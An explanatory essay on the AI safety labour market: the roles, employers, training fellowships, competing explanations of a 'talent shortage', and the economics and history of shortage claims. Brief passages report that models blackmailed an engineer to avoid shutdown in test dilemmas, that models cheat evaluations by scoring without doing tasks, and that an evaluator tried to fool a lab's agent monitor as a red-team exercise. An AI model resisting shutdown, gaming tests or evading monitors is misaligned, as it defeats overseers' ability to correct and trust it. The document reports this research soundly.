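# Is there a shortage of AI safety researchers, or a failure of pay and training?

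## The jobs, the employers and the four explanations

AI safety research is technical or policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including harm their developers did not intend. Evaluation, which is closely related, means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, either inside the company that developed it or at an outside body. Both differ in purpose from capabilities work, the research and engineering that makes AI systems more able, but they require many of the same skills. Safety and evaluation now have a small labour market with its own employers, training courses and donors. Employers regularly say they cannot find enough capable people, yet they and the training programmes turn away thousands of applicants a year.

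### What the researchers and evaluators do

Most technical safety researchers run experiments. Mikhail, who posted a guide to the field's training programmes on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, estimates that over 80% do empirical work. The rest do theory, which is close to mathematics and has far fewer jobs.

An example of the empirical kind comes from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. In 2025 its researchers found that models from across the industry sometimes did alarming things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three reasons Claude might do this: safety training that rewarded the wrong thing, a side effect of other training, or gaps in the safety training. They found that gaps were mostly to blame. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of chat,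 whereas in the dilemmas the model was acting on its own with software tools.

Training the model on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting a similar temptation reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%. A set of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice worked best. It matched the largest of the earlier sets with about 1/28 of the text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit.

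A project like this needs someone to choose the hypotheses and someone to build the datasets, run the training and examine the output closely. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, divides the work in much the same way. Research leads propose projects, set a direction and manage a team. Contributors carry out the research and need above all to be good programmers. At some large labs, the two roles have become less distinct.

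Evaluators spend less time on causes and more on measurement. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is probably the best-known outside evaluator. Its signature measure is the "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which an AI agent has an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how staff calculate it. They first get access to the model, choose the software that lets it use tools, and tune the set-up on a few trial tasks. The model then attempts each of the real tasks six times, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs take a day in theory, but the infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing, and models sometimes cheat by scoring points without doing the work. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before staff fit the curve that gives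 the time horizon. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model, and METR skips some models for lack of capacity.

The tests also become outdated as models improve. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because its tasks are too easy for the best models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were becoming harder to measure. So an evaluator has to keep building new tests while running the old ones. METR's job advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, accordingly requires strong software engineering, speed and attention to detail, and lists a feel for research, project management and good writing as extras. The person hired will also deal with regulators and contacts at the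 labs.

Some evaluation goes well beyond running tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for an assessment in early 2026, along with unpublished information about how the companies used them. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks, trying to disable or fool the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Very few people have done a job like that before, which may partly explain an employer's complaint that candidates lack experience.

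Evaluators do not claim that a good result certifies a model as safe. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers the science too young to support such certification, and describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of what a system can do and where it is vulnerable.

### The employers and who pays them

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, employ safety researchers and evaluators alongside a much larger capabilities staff. Investors and customers provide the money. A typical post is Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, whose sample projects include testing the company's own safety techniques by training a model to subvert them. The pay includes equity (company shares or options), which no charity or ministry can match. Labs also bring in outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes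 three arrangements: independent evaluations of risks such as biological or cyber misuse, reviews of OpenAI's own methods, and sessions where subject experts try the model on real tasks from their work. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding such work.

Nonprofit research groups and evaluators get most of their money from philanthropy. METR is funded by foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled donor funds, along with a small contract from the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI. To stay independent, it accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier-lab employees, though the labs give it large amounts of free use of their models. These rules also cut METR off from the richest source of money in the industry.

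Outside evaluators also depend on the labs choosing to cooperate with safety testing, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) pointed out. American states have begun to change that. Irwin's *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (2026) describes an Illinois law, passed in July, that has auditors check companies against their own safety promises, and a stronger Massachusetts bill that would require yearly compliance audits and an independent assessment of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Such laws would create a new type of employer, the independent verification organisation, and a staffing demand that did not exist two years ago.

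Governments run their own taxpayer-funded institutes. UK AISI, the prominent example, is a funder as well as an employer, and METR lists it among its supporters.

In universities, professors lead the research, teach, and supervise doctoral students, who fill most of the contributor roles in theoretical work. University budgets and grants from public agencies or foundations pay for both professors and students. Policy organisations, such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), study what governments should do and explain the technical side to officials. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, a typical publication, explains to policymakers what each kind of test measures. Foundations are the main funders of policy organisations too. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* also lists careers in security, advocacy, grantmaking and "fieldbuilding",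 which covers recruiting and training new entrants.

An employer's source of funding affects how it can respond when a post stays empty. A lab can quickly raise its offer if its managers think the hire is worth it. A nonprofit may have to ask its donors for more money, and a government institute has to follow public-sector pay rules.

### The usual way in

No single qualification leads to these jobs. Instead, a series of short programmes has developed over the past few years, most of them free to participants. Mikhail describes the order in which people tend to take them.

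The first step is an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, a training nonprofit, offers a five-day course on AI strategy and a six-day course on technical safety. In its *Technical AI Safety* course, an expert leads each discussion, and the intended students include people early in their careers who "don't know what the jobs are yet." The next step is practical training. ARENA, a four- to five-week bootcamp in London, teaches the engineering of modern AI models through programming exercises. Its material is free online, so rejected applicants can study it on their own.

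The next step is a fellowship, a fixed-term placement in which a small team does research under a senior mentor. The easier ones to get into are part-time, online and unpaid, and last about three months. Fellows in these aim for a first solid result, preferably a paper at a leading machine-learning conference. One attempt is often not enough, and Mikhail expects most people to need several.

The next step is a full-time, paid fellowship. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory for people outside the usual hiring channels, calls MATS the largest and best known. In its autumn 2026 round, MATS offered ten weeks in Berkeley or London with a mentor from a lab, a nonprofit or a similar group, $5,000 a month to live on, and $8,000 a month for computing. MATS says more than 80% of fellows then get an extension of six to twelve months. Many apply for a permanent job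 only after that. Someone who took each step once, with the shortest extension and no waits between steps, would need a little over a year.

Some candidates can skip the usual route. A machine-learning researcher with several publications can apply directly to the best fellowships or to employers. 80,000 Hours thinks a strong software engineer can apply for contributor roles without any background in machine learning. It quotes a rough test from Google DeepMind, which is that a candidate who can reproduce a typical paper in a few hundred hours is probably worth an interview. A doctorate takes four to six years and is still close to the default for anyone who wants to be a research lead.

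People drop out at every stage, for different reasons. The full-time fellowships accept only a small fraction of applicants. Mikhail thinks, going by anecdote, that the median person admitted already has a first-author paper at a top conference or something equivalent, so much of what the fellowships do may be to select people who can already do research rather than to train beginners. Others run out of time or money during the unpaid stage, even though they can combine it with a job. Application windows are short and open once or twice a year, so missing one can mean a six-month wait. The work is concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, which rules out some people who cannot move or get a visa.

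Fellows who finish their training still have to get hired. METR's *Careers*, for example, describes some mix of a coding screen, take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and a trial of about two days in the office. MATS now also runs a salaried residency with a "Bridge" track that includes help with finding a job, which suggests that fellows do not move smoothly into posts. Safety research also loses some people to capabilities work, because a leading AI company is often the best place to become a good machine-learning engineer, and people who go there for the experience may stay.

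### Unfilled posts and unplaced applicants

Employers should therefore have plenty of candidates to choose from, but several say they don't. Irwin reports that too few people have the right skills to staff auditors for a regime as demanding as the Massachusetts one, and quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, as saying "the AI universe is a very small one." *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, considers a shortage of people a bigger limit on its growth than money. Two months earlier, however, METR had credited "strong interest from candidates" for a run of excellent hires, some of them from top doctoral programmes. Meanwhile, trained people who have finished one or more fellowships keep applying for jobs without getting one.

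Four explanations are in circulation, and people who argue about "the talent shortage" often slide between them.

The simplest explanation is that the work is hard and too few people can do it well. On this view, most of the unsuccessful applicants couldn't do it well, and it takes years to produce more people who can. Higher pay at one employer would then mainly draw staff away from another.

Or the pay may be too low. The able people are doing capabilities work, trading or something else that pays better, and safety employers do not offer enough to attract them. Such an employer could fill its vacancy by paying more. Low pay is still the cause even if the employer has good reasons not to raise it, such as a fixed budget or the cost of giving all existing staff the same raise.

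A third possibility is that able people are applying, but training does not give them what employers want or selection fails to identify them. For example, the programmes reward research papers, whereas METR's evaluation advert puts engineering and speed first. Employers may also ask for experience that people can get only in the job. If this explanation is right, better courses or hiring tests would fill posts without anyone new entering the field.

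Finally, there may be too few funded posts. In that case, able and willing applicants go unhired because no employer has the money or the managers to take them on. That looks more like a surplus of researchers than a shortage in the ordinary sense, even if the world would be safer with ten times as many employed.

The four explanations call for different remedies, and the wrong remedy can do harm. More fellowships will help if people lack training, but if there are too few jobs, they will only produce more disappointed applicants.

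The problems these explanations describe can also cause one another. 80,000 Hours tells its readers that jobs in technical safety are hard to get "due to a shortage of managers". If that is correct, employers can be right that there are too few able people and juniors can be right that there are too few posts, because each missing research lead would have supervised four or five juniors.

Different explanations can hold for different parts of the field. Research leads may be scarce at any realistic salary, while a government institute may lose good engineers to the labs over pay. A capable career-changer may fail a badly designed screening test, and a newly published fellow may find that no one has the budget for another junior researcher.

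## What economists mean by a shortage, and how to test for one

Economists took up the question in the 1950s, when American companies and government agencies complained that they could not hire enough engineers and scientists. In an ordinary market, employers who want more workers than are available should bid up pay until some employers drop out and some workers come in. Economists found that the complaints arose partly because something was holding pay back, and partly because the people complaining meant something else by "shortage".

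### Unfilled jobs at the pay on offer

The definition closest to everyday use is excess demand. Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *Occupational Labor Shortages*, say an occupation has a shortage when, over a sustained period, employers want more workers than are available and willing to do the job at a particular wage, under particular conditions and in a particular place. Higher pay attracts more workers and leads employers to want fewer, so there is normally one level of pay at which the two numbers match. Below that level, the shortage is the difference between them. A claim that a field is 500 people short therefore means little without a stated level of pay.

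The word "sustained" also rules out ordinary vacancies, which every market has at any moment because people leave and hiring takes time. Barnow and colleagues cite an older definition, by Franke and Sobel in 1970, that counts only posts "for which there were budgeted funds". By that definition, a charity that wants five more researchers but has no money to hire them has a fundraising problem rather than a shortage of researchers.

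A field can also have too few workers of one kind and too many of another. American statistics count all computer programmers as one occupation, although an employer who needs one programming language may have no use for someone who knows only another. A single figure for AI safety would likewise combine research leads with recent fellows.

Pay can be below the level that balances supply and demand because demand has jumped, supply has fallen, or somebody caps pay. US government agencies, for example, traditionally start new economics PhDs at a fixed grade, which in some years pays less than the market rate. The armed forces cannot pay doctors the market rate, so they set up their own medical school, which charges no fees and requires graduates to serve for years. Folk (1968), in *The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers*, called a shortage caused by a pay cap a "controlled price" shortage,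 and wrote that engineers were "simply not worth their cost" to employers who set their ceiling below the market rate.

Employers that cap pay may fill jobs with less capable people instead of leaving them empty, and a count of vacancies would miss this. American public schools at the time paid all teachers on one scale and could not offer more for mathematics. According to Folk, unqualified and untrained teachers ended up teaching a substantial part of high-school mathematics classes. He also suspected, but could not prove, that the government's engineers and scientists had become weaker than those in industry.

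### Pay that rises faster than other people's

In 1957 David Blank and George Stigler proposed testing for a shortage using pay records rather than employers' opinions. They defined a shortage as a situation in which the number of workers available grows more slowly than the number demanded "at the salaries paid in the recent past". Employers then compete for the scarce workers, which raises those workers' pay relative to other occupations. Blank and Stigler found that engineers' relative pay had fallen over the first half of the twentieth century, and concluded that there had been no shortage of engineers up to at least 1955.

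Arrow and Capron (1959) objected in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* that nobody had complained about the market for engineers until after the Korean War, so only the last few years mattered. Engineers' relative pay had begun to rise in those years. With more data, Folk confirmed the rise relative to the pay of all employees and of manufacturing workers, but not relative to the other professions. Folk remarked that Blank and Stigler had "simply published too soon."

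The answer thus depended on the starting year and the comparison group, and the same would be true in AI safety. The obvious comparison is with pay for capabilities work, which many safety researchers could do. But if the labs want more safety and capabilities researchers and pay for both doubles, the ratio of their pay stays the same and the test would show no shortage of either. A comparison with the pay of software engineers in general would give a different answer.

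Even with the right comparison, the test can err in both directions. Pay can rise steadily in a market where employers fill every post within weeks, and Blank and Stigler would call that a shortage. Under a pay cap, posts can stay empty for years without pay rising, and the test would miss that shortage.

### Pay that chases growing demand

Arrow and Capron's own explanation of the engineers' case was a "dynamic shortage". Employers take time to learn that the going rate has risen, and more time to act on it. If demand keeps growing in the meantime, pay is always catching up, and posts stay empty at the salaries that similar people currently get. The idea grew out of work at the research organisation RAND, where Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958), in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, had asked in what sense a shortage can exist at all.

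The model needs only a few lines of algebra. Let P be annual pay in thousands of dollars and t the time in years. Employers want D researchers and S are willing to work:

D = a + gt − bP

S = c + dP

Here g is the number of posts by which demand grows each year, b is the number of posts employers drop for each extra $1,000 of pay, and d is the number of people each extra $1,000 brings in. The letters a and c are starting values. The number of unfilled posts, X, is the difference between D and S:

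X = (a − c) + gt − (b + d)P

Employers raise pay in proportion to the posts they cannot fill, at a rate of kX a year. The number of unfilled posts therefore changes at the rate

dX/dt = g − k(b + d)X

Growth in demand adds g unfilled posts a year, and rising pay removes k(b + d)X of them. When few posts are unfilled, pay rises slowly and the shortage grows. It stops growing when the two effects cancel out, at

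X = g / (k(b + d))

From then on pay rises by kX, which is g/(b + d), every year.

In an invented example, demand for safety researchers grows by 200 posts a year, each extra $1,000 of pay reduces unfilled posts by 5, and employers raise pay by $100 a year for every unfilled post. If the market starts in balance, it has about 157 unfilled posts after one year, 253 after two and 367 after five. The number levels off at 400, where pay rises by $40,000 a year, just enough to offset the 200 new posts. An immediate raise of $80,000 would then end the shortage. But employers take two years to raise pay that much, and by then the pay needed to clear the market has risen by another $80,000.

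If employers reacted twice as fast, the shortage would fall to 200 posts, but pay would still rise by $40,000 a year, because that rate does not depend on k. A weaker response to pay would increase both the shortage and the yearly pay rise. Training takes years, as it did for engineers, so a raise may bring in few people at first. If each $1,000 raise closed the gap by only 2.5 posts, 800 posts would be unfilled and pay would rise by $80,000 a year.

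This kind of shortage ends when demand stops growing faster than supply. If demand in the original case stopped growing, the number of unfilled posts would halve about every 17 months. New training programmes can have the same effect, because the shortage depends on how much faster demand grows than supply would grow if pay stayed the same.

*Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958) extended the model to linked markets, such as those for engineers, physicists and mathematicians, who can partly do one another's work. When demand grows in one market, pay usually rises in all of them, and employers whose own demand has not grown still end up with unfilled posts because their workers can earn more in the other markets. A safety nonprofit that wants no more staff than last year could therefore run short just because frontier labs are hiring for capabilities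 work.

This catching up can take years, as it has in nursing. Long, Goldfarb and Goldfarb (2008), in *Explanations for Persistent Nursing Shortages*, compared vacancy rates in American hospitals from 1979 to 2006 with nurses' pay and enrolment in nursing schools. Pay rose two to three years after vacancies did, and enrolment rose about two years after pay. They find the dynamic model incomplete because it does not explain why employers are so slow to raise pay. One reason they suggest is that hospitals must renegotiate their charges with insurers before they have more to spend.

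### Fewer people than the world needs

Some shortage claims are about how many workers are needed, not about the labour market. Suppose developing AI safely would take 5,000 safety researchers, and employers have 1,500 posts, all of them filled. There is then a need-based gap of 3,500 people but no shortage in the economist's sense. Arrow and Capron thought many of the claims about engineers were of this kind. The people making them believed the country ought to employ more engineers, so their real concern was "a shortage of demand".

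A need-based gap is problematic because its size depends on the goal. Folk cites a National Planning Association study that projected a deficit of 147,700 American scientists and engineers if the aim was to maintain growth, and 378,000 if it was to achieve national goals. In 1988, a federal commission on nursing considered a definition based on clinical need but rejected it because it saw no objective way to measure the gap.

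Even so, Barnow and colleagues think a society should ask whether it likes what the market produces. There is good reason to ask this in AI safety, because most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people who pay nothing towards it, so employers and donors may well fund too few posts. But the estimate of need does not show whether anyone could fill the extra posts.

The two ideas are easy to confuse. Long and colleagues describe "professional standards" shortages, in which a hospital has fewer nurses than its professionals think good care requires, though it may not have the budget to hire more. They believe these shortages are much of the reason nurses always seem scarce.

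### Employers that would have to raise everyone's pay

Vacancies can also last indefinitely without any growth in demand. The usual explanation is monopsony, which strictly means a market with a single buyer, though economists also use the word for any employer large or distinctive enough that it has to raise pay to grow.

In another invented case, each researcher is worth $300,000 a year to a group that does unusual work. A few enthusiasts would join for little pay, but the group has to tempt everyone else away from other jobs. To employ L researchers, it must pay each of them $100,000 plus $10,000 times L. Nine researchers at $190,000 cost $1.71 million, ten at $200,000 cost $2 million, and eleven at $210,000 cost $2.31 million. The group hires a tenth researcher because that adds $290,000 to the payroll, slightly less than the researcher is worth. It doesn't hire an eleventh because that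 would add $310,000, which is the $210,000 salary plus a $10,000 raise for each of the other ten.

Yet it would take an eleventh or fifteenth person at $200,000, because each would bring in $100,000 more than they cost. It may well advertise the job all year. If many employers competed for the same researchers, they would bid pay up to $300,000, and twenty people would take the job.

Donald Yett used this argument in 1970 to explain why American hospitals were always short of nurses. Sullivan (1989), in *Monopsony Power in the Market for Nurses*, describes the dispute that followed. Sherwin Rosen replied that nurses could find work outside hospitals, and that many trained nurses moved freely in and out of work, so no hospital could hold pay down by much. Yett answered that most big-city hospital associations had programmes to standardise wages, which amounted to collusion. Sullivan argued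 that hospitals can hold pay down without colluding if nurses see the jobs as different, for instance in location, safety or type of patient. The same seems likely to hold for AI safety employers, since they differ in methods, mission and whether they also build the models.

The evidence on nurses is mixed. Most of the early studies that Sullivan reviews found lower pay where a few hospitals did most of the hiring, but the one with arguably the best pay data found no such link. Sullivan estimated how far a nurse's value to the hospital exceeds the wage. He put this gap at about 79% when employment changes over one year, but only 26% over three years, because nurses have more time to move. The gap in the invented case is 50%. Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs (2010) count Sullivan's study among those that found that hospitals have very little power over nurses' wages, although Sullivan called even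 the three-year figure "substantial". Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs report more evidence of employers' power over teachers' pay.

Long and colleagues raise a different objection. Hospital surveys cover budgeted vacancies, and a hospital has no reason to keep budgeting for a post it knows it cannot fill at its chosen wage. The objection is weaker for a standing advert for exceptional candidates, which costs almost nothing and may not correspond to a budgeted post.

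Whether to call this a shortage is partly a matter of taste. The employer wants more people at the pay it offers, but it could hire them by paying more and has chosen not to. It may also be able to hire more cheaply with a signing bonus, which goes only to the newcomer and so avoids raises for existing staff. If the research group could negotiate pay separately with each person, the eleventh would cost it $210,000 and it would keep hiring up to twenty. But colleagues who find out may resent the unequal pay, and employers often care about fairness between staff.

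### When grants pay the salaries

A profit-seeking firm compares what a researcher brings in with what the researcher costs, so if the work becomes more valuable, the firm can raise pay and hire more people at the same time. An employer with a fixed grant cannot do both. Long and colleagues model such an employer as a "funds-constrained" hospital, in which the number of nurses multiplied by their pay always equals the budget. Similarly, a charity with $2 million for salaries can employ ten researchers at $200,000 or eight at $250,000. If the labs push up the going rate, the charity will employ fewer researchers, but it may have no vacancies because its director will budget for fewer posts.

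In the same model, "premier" hospitals pay more to keep experienced staff. Every nurse applies to them first, and they turn some away. The poorer hospital hires from those who remain. If its budget is small, it pays less than the premier hospitals and still fills every post it has budgeted for. Budgeted posts stay empty only when it has enough money to match premier pay and the area has run out of trained nurses. Offering higher pay would not fill those posts, because the premier hospitals would outbid it.

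Applied to AI safety, the nursing model would imply that a charity is short of money if it pays little and has no vacancies, and short of people if it matches the labs' pay and still cannot fill its posts. The model assumes that few nurses prefer a poorer employer for its mission, so it leaves them out, but there may be many such workers in AI safety. The pay they give up is called a compensating differential, and it lets a charity pay somewhat less than a lab without paying too little.

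Anthony Heyes argued in 2005 that low pay can be useful when an employer cannot easily observe how carefully people work, because it puts off applicants without a vocation. Long and colleagues doubt that this works when employers compete, because devoted nurses will also move to hospitals that pay more. Other critics have pointed out that low pay damages morale, and that some employers who report shortages ask the government for help to raise wages, which they would be unlikely to do if low pay suited them.

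The effect of a new grant depends on whether more able people are available to hire. Suppose employers spend $20 million on 100 able researchers at $200,000 each, and donors add $5 million. If no one else can do the work, competition raises pay to $250,000 and there are still 100 researchers. If enough other able people would take a job at $200,000, employers can use the $5 million to hire 25 more. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2000) criticises American innovation policymakers for subsidising companies' demand for scientists without considering whether universities would train more of them.

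### Reading the signs

No single measure shows whether a shortage exists. Britain's Migration Advisory Committee has used 14 measures of vacancies, pay and employment to decide which occupations should get more immigrants. In *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (2013), Barnow, Trutko and Piatak call a rise in the number and duration of vacancies the best indication of a shortage. But the United States did not collect vacancy figures for most occupations, so they relied instead on relative pay and on what employers did.

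Employers who cannot fill posts usually start with cheap, easily reversed measures, such as wider advertising or overtime. Later they may relax their requirements, train people themselves or raise pay. An employer that has complained of a shortage for years but done nothing except advertise is probably not very short of staff. Employers' actions are better evidence than their statements, because claiming a shortage can help them win more visas and denying one can help them in pay negotiations.

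Vacancy counts can also overstate a shortage. DePasquale cites an American Hospital Association figure of 116,000 vacant nursing posts in 2007, a vacancy rate of 8.1%. But Long and colleagues report that the association's survey of hospital leaders that year had a response rate of only 17%, and they suspect that hospitals worried about vacancies were more likely to reply. Some hospitals also count a post as vacant while a temporary nurse is doing the job. The time taken to fill a post is harder to inflate, but it may reflect slow hiring as much as a lack of candidates.

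The number of applicants per post is easy to misread. If the same 100 people all apply for 20 posts, every post has 100 applicants, but there are only five people per post. If only ten of the 100 can do the work, half the posts will stay empty. A more useful figure is the number of different people employers would be happy to hire.

The table below shows, for each of the four explanations, what to expect if it alone were true. A lack of able people and a failure of training or selection look similar from outside because both produce long vacancies and many rejected applications. To tell them apart, someone has to follow the rejected applicants and see whether they do well in similar jobs elsewhere or after a few months' training. A lack of able people is also easily mistaken for low pay, because an employer that fills a post by raising its offer may only have taken a researcher from another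 safety group. The test of low pay is therefore whether higher offers bring people in from outside the field.

| Explanation | Pay | Vacancies | Time to fill | Applicants per post | Effect of new money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few able people | Rises faster than in comparable work, unless capped | Persist even at employers that pay the most | Long, even after a general raise | Possibly many, but few whom any employer would hire; the best have several offers | Mostly raises pay and moves staff between employers; total staff grows only as fast as new people learn the work |
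| Pay too low | Below what the same people can earn elsewhere, and slow to rise | Concentrated at low-paying employers | Long at present pay, much shorter after a raise | Few strong ones; many refuse offers or leave for better pay | Fills posts if spent on pay; adds vacancies if spent on more posts at the old pay |
| Training or selection fails | Under little pressure from competing offers; a raise brings more applications but few extra hires | Exist alongside able people without jobs | Long, but shorter if the employer changes its tests or trains recruits | Many, including rejected people who later do well elsewhere | Does little if spent on posts alone; fills them if spent on better tests or training on the job |
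| Too few funded posts | Flat or falling | Few with a budget behind them | Short | Many whom employers would gladly hire | Quickly adds staff at present pay |

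## What became of earlier shortage claims in science and engineering

American officials, employers and universities have repeatedly warned of a coming shortage of scientists and engineers since the Second World War. In *Falling Behind?*, a history of these warnings, Teitelbaum (2014) concluded that the claims of widespread shortage being made at the time conflicted with nearly all the available evidence. In each earlier boom and bust, as he describes it, the warnings persuaded politicians, the government quickly expanded the supply of scientists, and the enthusiasm or the demand faded a few years later. The graduates' disappointment made scientific careers less attractive to younger students, which contributed to the next alarm.

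### Engineers in the 1950s

The employers who complained of a shortage of engineers in the 1950s had more defence work than engineers to do it. Others in the public debate compared the United States with the Soviet Union, which was training engineers in large numbers. Neither argument included an estimate of how many engineers American employers would hire at a given salary.

Pay records suggest that these employers were partly right for a while. Engineers' relative pay rose after the Korean War, which fits Arrow and Capron's "dynamic shortage" better than the idea that the country was unable to produce engineers.

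After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Congress paid for student loans and graduate fellowships, and spending on space and defence research rose sharply. Federal money therefore increased supply and demand together. When the government cut back around 1970, many newly trained scientists and engineers could not find the careers they had prepared for. According to a Physics Today review of Teitelbaum's book, the booms and busts of the past 70 years often followed rises and falls in government funding. The employers of the early 1950s may have been right about their own vacancies, but those vacancies were a poor guide to how many engineers the country would employ fifteen years later.

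### The shortfall of 675,000

The best-known shortage forecast came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of American university research. *NSF Review* (Wells, 1992), testimony to Congress from its audit office, traces the forecast's history. In 1984 the White House science office asked the NSF to analyse the supply of and demand for scientists and engineers. The resulting "pipeline study" of April 1987 projected a cumulative shortfall of 692,000 bachelor's degrees in natural science and engineering between 1985 and 2010. Later versions put the shortfall at 675,000, which became the better-known figure.

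The NSF defined a shortfall as the difference between a historical or expected value and an actual or adjusted one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that colleges award 200,000 science degrees a year, and that smaller generations of students will reduce this to an average of 172,000 over the next 25 years. The shortfall is 28,000 a year, or 700,000 in all. This calculation compares only numbers of graduates, so the result would be the same if employers wanted twice as many scientists or half as many.

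Most people who heard the NSF's number took it to mean a shortage. *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage* (Mervis, 1991) reported that the number had strengthened the case for more federal spending on science education and research, some of which the NSF would distribute. A congressional subcommittee was by then investigating whether politics had influenced the forecast. Mervis also reported that the NSF's own advisory panel had criticised the methods of Peter House, the analyst in charge.

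The NSF gave the subcommittee the names of nine people who it said had reviewed the study. When the auditors contacted them, eight said they had provided no formal comments, and the ninth could not remember. NSF officials said that by "review" they had meant "professional interaction". Wells found that the internal approval had followed the agency's procedures. But the NSF's head of public affairs had refused to let the study appear as an NSF report, so it came out with a disclaimer that it was not official policy. The division mailed the study to more than 2,000 people and released the results eight more times.

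The shortage was supposed to begin in the late 1980s. *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* (West, 1994) reported that a panel of experts had concluded that it "has never materialized" and that many fields had a surplus of trained workers. Physics was among the worst-affected fields. Of the new physicists who earned American doctorates in 1991 and stayed in the country, 30% took potentially permanent jobs. For the class of 1993, the share was 20%, and 6% were unemployed. The share in potentially permanent jobs had recovered to 49% by 1998, during the technology boom.

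### Why students overshoot

The swings between shortage and surplus have a standard explanation. An engineering degree takes four years, so students have to guess what engineers will earn when they graduate. In 1976 the economist Richard Freeman modelled engineering students as if they looked only at current pay. Economists call this a cobweb model, after the pattern it makes on a supply-and-demand graph.

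Let N be the number of new engineers graduating in a year, in thousands, and W their starting salary, in thousands of dollars. In an invented example, the market is steady at 10,000 graduates and $80,000 until demand jumps. From then on

W(t) = 150 − 5N(t)

N(t + 4) = 10 + 0.16 × (W(t) − 80)

In the first equation, each extra 1,000 graduates lowers the starting salary by $5,000. In the second, each extra $1,000 of salary attracts 160 more students, who graduate four years later.

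| Years after demand jumps | New engineers | Starting salary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | 13,200 | $84,000 |
| 8 | 10,640 | $96,800 |
| 12 | 12,690 | $86,600 |
| Eventually | 11,780 | $91,100 |

Employers would complain of a shortage in year 0 and again in year 8, and graduates would complain of a glut in between, even though demand changed only once. Each swing is 80% as large as the one before, because 5 × 0.16 is 0.8. If students responded strongly enough to raise this product above 1, the swings would grow.

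Students who thought ahead would realise that others had also noticed the $100,000 salaries, and fewer would enrol. If they all forecast perfectly, about 11,780 would graduate in year 4 and the market would settle at once. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, tested whether engineers behave more like these forward-looking students. In their model, pay depends on the total stock of engineers and on demand, including research spending. The number of entrants depends on expected career earnings, the attractions of other professions, and how many people entered the year before. Each year's stock is the previous year's, minus those who leave, plus the new entrants.

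The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes how Ryoo and Rosen tried several assumptions about what students expect to earn. In one version, students looked only at current pay, as in the cobweb model. In others, they used past pay, estimates of future pay, or both. Ryoo and Rosen concluded that students were at least partly forward-looking, so supply should swing less than the cobweb model predicts. They agreed with Freeman that students respond strongly to career prospects, but disagreed with him about how badly students overshoot.

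Doctorates are a harder case, because students must forecast further ahead and turning points appear in the data only years after they happen. The National Academies add that students may overestimate their ability relative to others', and enrol even when they know that the typical graduate earns little. They also point out that research grants pay for doctoral students and postdocs to staff projects, so a rise in grants can create demand for students that is unrelated to demand for people who have finished their training.

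In 1998, Congress began a five-year expansion of the National Institutes of Health budget. Pay and employment in biomedical research rose, but a biomedical doctorate can take six years or more, so many of the new researchers finished their training after the growth had stopped. By 2010, only 7.6% of new life-science PhDs were finding tenure-track jobs within three years.

### The dispute over STEM workers

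The argument resumed in 2013, when Congress was considering bills to admit more skilled foreign workers. Technology companies said they could not find enough Americans trained in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). A year earlier, a council of presidential advisers had said that the country would need about a million more STEM professionals over the next decade than it was on course to produce. This was a need-based gap, because the advisers' goal was for the United States to keep its lead in science.

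Salzman, Kuehn and Lowell (2013), in *Guestworkers in the High-Skill U.S. Labor Market*, found no sign of a shortage. American colleges produced two STEM graduates for every one hired into a STEM job. In engineering and in computer science, they produced 50% more graduates than the field hired. After inflation, pay in information technology (IT) was still close to its late-1990s level. The number of temporary foreign workers kept rising, and the number available for IT jobs in 2011 was about a third of the number of all college graduates who started an IT job that year.

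The ratio of graduates to jobs is weaker evidence against a shortage than it looks, because many people study biology or physics without intending to practise it, and the data on graduates' jobs come from 2009, during a recession. ASEE Prism, a magazine for engineering educators, quotes Salzman as saying that 60 to 70% of engineering graduates get an engineering job in a typical year, but only 52% did in 2009. Even at the usual rate, colleges produce at least 40% more engineers than engineering employers hire.

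Of the computer science graduates who had taken jobs outside IT, 32% said there were no IT jobs available and 53% said they had found something better. The first answer suggests that there were too few posts, and the second that IT employers were offering too little. Neither suggests that the country was training too few people.

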